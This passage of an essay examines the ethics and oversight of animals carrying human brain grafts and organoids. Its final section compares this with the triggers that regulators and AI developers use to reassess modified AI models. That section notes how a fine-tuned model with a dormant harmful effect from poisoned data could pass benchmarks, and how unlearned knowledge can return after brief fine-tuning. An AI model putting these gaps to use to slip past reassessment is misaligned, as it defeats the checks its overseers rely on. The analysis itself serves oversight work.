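Chen and colleagues thought that the grafts of the time were more likely to do harm than good, because the surgeon has to make a cavity in the brain. They cite the maze experiment by Mansour and colleagues as evidence, as do Kataoka and colleagues, and both groups say the mice with grafts did worse. That is hard to reconcile with the results described earlier, in which those mice made fewer mistakes on the first day and lost their advantage on the second. The worry about surgical damage is reasonable, but this experiment gives it little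 support.

Chen and colleagues estimate how far an animal's abilities could go by imagining a rat whose whole brain consists of human neurons. An ordinary rat's brain weighs about two grams and has around 200 million neurons. Human neurons are less densely packed, so the same weight of human brain would have about 143 million. If the skull stretched to two or three times normal size, the total might reach 430 million. A magpie, which can recognise itself in a mirror, has between 741 and 897 million. The rat's human neurons would therefore need to be roughly two to four times as powerful as the magpie's for the rat to match it.

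This is a rough guide at best, as Chen and colleagues accept, since nobody knows what makes a brain self-aware. Neuron counts are also less reassuring when the concern is suffering. According to *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), the report of the November 2025 Asilomar Conference, some organoids have one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee, and scientists increasingly regard honeybees as potentially sentient. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* makes the more basic objection that moral status depends on what a thing can do or feel, so no number of neurons is enough to confer it.

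The anatomical argument is also out of date. It depends on the graft being small and the rest of the brain being the animal's own, so it does not apply to the xenocortical mice.

### Is the threshold too high?

Erler distinguishes full moral status from the partial status that laboratory animals have now. Researchers must look after a mouse's welfare, but they may cause it some discomfort and kill it if the science is important enough. Full moral status would rule out using the animal in harmful research without its consent, as it does for people.

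Many experts think that no animal with a graft is anywhere near that point. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many universities and journals follow, warned in 2021 that talk of human-like cognition in this research could mislead the public. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun, who helped to write the guidelines, argues that self-consciousness requires beliefs about one's own beliefs, which depend on language. Even a normal human brain needs years of care and social contact to develop it, and laboratory mice are not raised that way.

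On this view, chimpanzees may not qualify either. Hyun cites a 1999 paper in which only 73 of 163 chimpanzees recognised themselves in a mirror, and he doubts that passing this test would show the kind of self-consciousness he means.

Erler thinks this sets the threshold too high. Australia, Japan, the European Union and the United States have banned or severely restricted invasive research on chimpanzees. If a chimpanzee deserves that protection without meeting Hyun's standard, an animal with a graft should not have to meet it to be protected. Erler borrows the philosopher David DeGrazia's idea of a "borderline person", a being with enough of a person's traits that it is unclear whether it is one.

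The argument from chimpanzees is strong against people who support those restrictions because of what chimpanzees are like, but weaker against people who support them for other reasons, such as the lack of any scientific need for the experiments. Erler also doesn't estimate how soon any animal will reach the lower threshold. A mouse would have a very long way to go. The height of the threshold matters most for monkeys, because they would have less far to go and researchers have already transplanted human organoids into them.

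Some reassurance about current grafts relies on observation rather than on a threshold. Kataoka and colleagues report that Sergiu Pașca, who led the Stanford work, said his group saw no distress or enhancement in the rats, and that Hyun described the results the same way. Those statements accurately report what the group found, but its tests could easily have missed a gain in capacity.

The sceptics are probably right that current rodents with brain grafts do not have human-like minds. Even so, the mouse with sharper hearing needs a quieter cage, whatever its moral status.

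### What the guidelines require

The National Academies' 2021 committee concluded in its *Findings of the Committee* that decisions about how to oversee this research "depend in large part" on whether the host animal will have altered capacities. The committee recognised that pain and consciousness are hard to define or measure. But an animal with a graft, unlike an organoid in a dish, has a body and behaves, so researchers can compare it with a host without human cells.

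The committee preferred this comparison between two groups of mice to a search for human-like abilities, because it avoids the scientific dispute over whether any single ability is uniquely human. Many animals have empathy or imitative learning in some form. The same approach works for emotions. Rodents probably have them anyway, so it is more useful to ask whether the graft has altered them.

Which mouse to use for comparison depends on what the reviewers want to know. To decide how to house a xenocortical mouse, they need to know how it differs from an ordinary mouse, but not why, because the cause is irrelevant to the animal's comfort. If they are deciding whether to allow a larger graft, they need to know what the human tissue contributed, which requires comparing the mouse with hosts that have no graft.

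In the United States, the main reviewers are institutional animal care and use committees, which approve each experiment on animals at their institution. The National Academies found this system well developed but warned that some committees may lack members who know enough about grafts or how to interpret the animals' behaviour. The National Academies also described three tiers of research, in which some goes ahead under existing procedures, some needs extra scrutiny and some should not happen yet. They said that signs of enhanced capacities would call for wider discussion, and suggested pausing when an animal behaves in ways unusual for its species.

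According to Farahany and Seth, however, the committee's examples would put transplants into newborn mice in the tier that needs no extra review, and the report does not define what would move an experiment into a higher tier. Researchers could follow this advice and still not know how large a change in memory should make them stop.

The ISSCR's 2021 guidelines leave a similar gap, because they do not list the capacities to measure or the findings that should lead to a pause. They treat transplants after birth as generally of little concern, but call for more care when the tissue goes into the central nervous system. Under the guidelines, researchers should collect baseline data on behaviour, run pilot studies and keep monitoring the animals' welfare. Farahany and Seth report that a 2025 update left these provisions unchanged. For rodents that receive a graft soon after birth, the baseline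 has to come from other animals.

Some American laws depend entirely on how an animal was made. Louisiana and Arizona prohibit creating a nonhuman life form whose brain comes wholly or mostly from human neural tissue, but they exempt transplants of human tissue into animals that are no longer embryos. The exemption makes sense if later transplants always have smaller effects. The xenocortical mice received their grafts after birth and are a counterexample, at least in how much human tissue they carry.

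Participants at the Asilomar meeting pointed out that committees reviewing animal experiments ordinarily assume they already know a species' abilities when they judge whether the suffering a procedure will cause is acceptable. If the procedure might change those abilities, the usual criteria may not be enough. Some participants wanted wider reviews to consider whether an experiment could alter morally relevant capacities, and which signs of distress should end the experiment.

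The Asilomar Conference did not set such criteria, but its report recommends a two- to three-year process to draft practical guidelines and monitor the field. Participants generally preferred light-touch guidance to binding regulation, and warned against banning research because of speculation. They also discussed which combinations of size, complexity and function might trigger compulsory review, but mainly for organoids in a dish. The case for a permanent process is strong, since the ISSCR has substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years and the National Academies write such reports only when someone funds them.

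### Triggers, tests and reports

In October 2026, Farahany and Seth proposed making review by independent experts compulsory before research passes certain thresholds. Stanford's team voluntarily consulted an outside board about the xenocortical mice.

Reviewers could recognise some of the thresholds from an experiment's plan. These include letting the human tissue mature beyond the stage it reached in the xenocortical study, using an embryo as the host, moving to a new species, or transplanting an assembloid (several organoids joined together). Other thresholds depend on what happens to the animals. Any sign that an animal had gained a capacity unusual for its species, or had worse welfare than an ordinary animal, would trigger a review.

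The first kind of trigger is more dependable because it does not require anyone to detect a change in capacity. If a laboratory has to stop for review whenever it keeps grafts alive for longer, an insensitive memory test cannot make it miss the review. The second kind can catch unexpected changes, but only if the tests are sensitive enough.

Farahany and Seth therefore want a standard set of tests covering emotion and welfare, consciousness, and human-like cognition. In one candidate test for consciousness, an animal might repeatedly hear four identical tones followed by a different one, until it comes to expect the odd tone at the end. Five identical tones would then break the pattern, even though no tone differs from its neighbours, and researchers would look for a response. Another candidate tests whether an animal can keep building new associations on old ones. For human-like cognition,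 Farahany and Seth suggest testing sensitivity to right angles and symmetry, which seems unusually strong in people, though some other primates may share it.

No single test can establish that a mouse is conscious. Farahany and Seth say that the closer xenocortical mice score to ordinary mice, the more evidence there is that they have at least a mouse-like form of consciousness. Although normal scores seemed to be a reason not to worry about the Stanford rats, normal scores on these tests would be a reason to take the experiences of an animal born with almost no cortex more seriously.

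They would also require reports at three stages:

| When | What the researchers report |
|---|---|
| Before the transplant | Source and age of the tissue; species, strain and age of the host; planned end of the study and the reasons for it; how mature the graft should be by then |
| At fixed intervals during the study | Welfare and behaviour, to committees that can change, pause or end the study |
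| With the published results | Maturity and cell types of the graft; whether it was an organoid or an assembloid; its network activity; results of the standard tests |

The record of a graft would be based on the "system card" that an AI developer publishes with a new model, which describes the model's safeguards and how it behaved in tests. Unlike a system card, the record would start before the graft exists. It would combine all three kinds of evidence (the animal's history, measurements inside its brain and its behaviour), and a common format would make experiments easier to compare.

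The proposal does not specify how many animals to test or how small a difference must be to count as none. Adding an equivalence margin for each test would be a small change and would make the reports much more informative.

### Evidence that requires making the animal

Farahany and Seth acknowledge that evidence about what these animals are like "can only come from creating the animals to begin with". Better reports cannot remove this difficulty. If it would be wrong to create a mouse that suffers in some new way, researchers may not find out that a mouse suffers this way until they have made it.

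One response is not to start this research at all. The National Academies discuss a version of this view, which holds that small increases in mental ability would leave no obvious place to stop. But a strict ban would end research that might help people with serious brain diseases. Farahany and Seth recommend proceeding in stages, with checkpoints set in advance. A researcher who wanted to move from mice to pigs or monkeys would have to show what could be done in the new host that can't be done in a rodent.

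Small steps limit how many animals an unexpected result would affect. They also give reviewers a reason to examine the graft between steps, because the tissue's maturity may give some warning before behaviour changes. A small step could still have a large effect, since an ability might appear suddenly when enough connections form.

Staged research is in tension with good statistics. Rules on animal research require scientists to use as few animals as they can, and a cautious pilot study is smaller still. Finding no change in six mice would be a poor reason to go on to make sixty. It would be better to decide beforehand which large harms the pilot could detect, and to treat subtler changes as an open question at the next stage.

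### Modified AI models

A developer can test a modified AI model before releasing it, and so gather evidence before the public faces any risk. The rules for models therefore focus on which changes are large enough to require another assessment.

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 cover what happens when another company modifies one. A voluntary EU code of practice, published the same month for developers of the most capable models, sets out when a new model may count as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contain their companies' own triggers. The table uses OpenAI's April 2025 version and Anthropic's October 2024 version, which Anthropic has since revised.

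| Source of the rule | Condition | Consequence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | The modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original | The modifier takes on a provider's duties for the change | Training record |
| EU code of practice | Benchmark scores no higher than the assessed model's, apart from a negligible error; no materially different risk scenarios; no known difference likely to raise the risk | The developer need not bring in outside evaluators for that risk | Behaviour, plus what the developer knows about the model |
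| OpenAI | An update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability, or a change such as releasing the weights makes the old assessment inapplicable | A new assessment | Behaviour and conditions of use |
| Anthropic | Automated tests show a gain equivalent to four times the training computation, or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated | A full new assessment | Behaviour or development record |

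None of these conditions requires a measurement inside the model, such as a probe or a comparison of weights.

The Commission's threshold is easy to check, but the amount of computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models dangerous biology, they used only about 0.05 per cent as many tokens as the original training. The fine-tuning that made GPT-4o give harmful advice about fishing trips also used very little computation by this standard. The guidelines present the threshold as an indication of when a modification is significant, and it may be a sensible way to spare small companies a provider's paperwork. But a model modified with less computation may still differ from the original in its capacities or tendencies.

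The code's test for similar models requires something closer to equivalence. It is one-sided, because a fall in a dangerous ability does not matter, and it lets the developer decide how much error is negligible. On a benchmark with only a few hundred questions, chance could hide a gain large enough to matter.

Benchmarks could also miss a dormant effect. A model fine-tuned on the poisonous fish recipes might score no higher than the original on any test of dangerous knowledge. The condition about known differences could still catch it, because a developer who had read the training data would have good reason to expect trouble. If nobody had read the data, the model could pass because there would be no known difference.

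OpenAI's trigger for releasing weights makes sense under the working definition of a capacity, because release raises the retraining budget without changing the weights. Anthropic's 2024 policy partly covered this in the assessment itself. Evaluators were to test versions without safety training, and to assume that attackers might steal the weights and had realistic resources to improve the model. An unlearned model that recovered its knowledge after brief fine-tuning should fail such an assessment, even if it refused every question from ordinary users.
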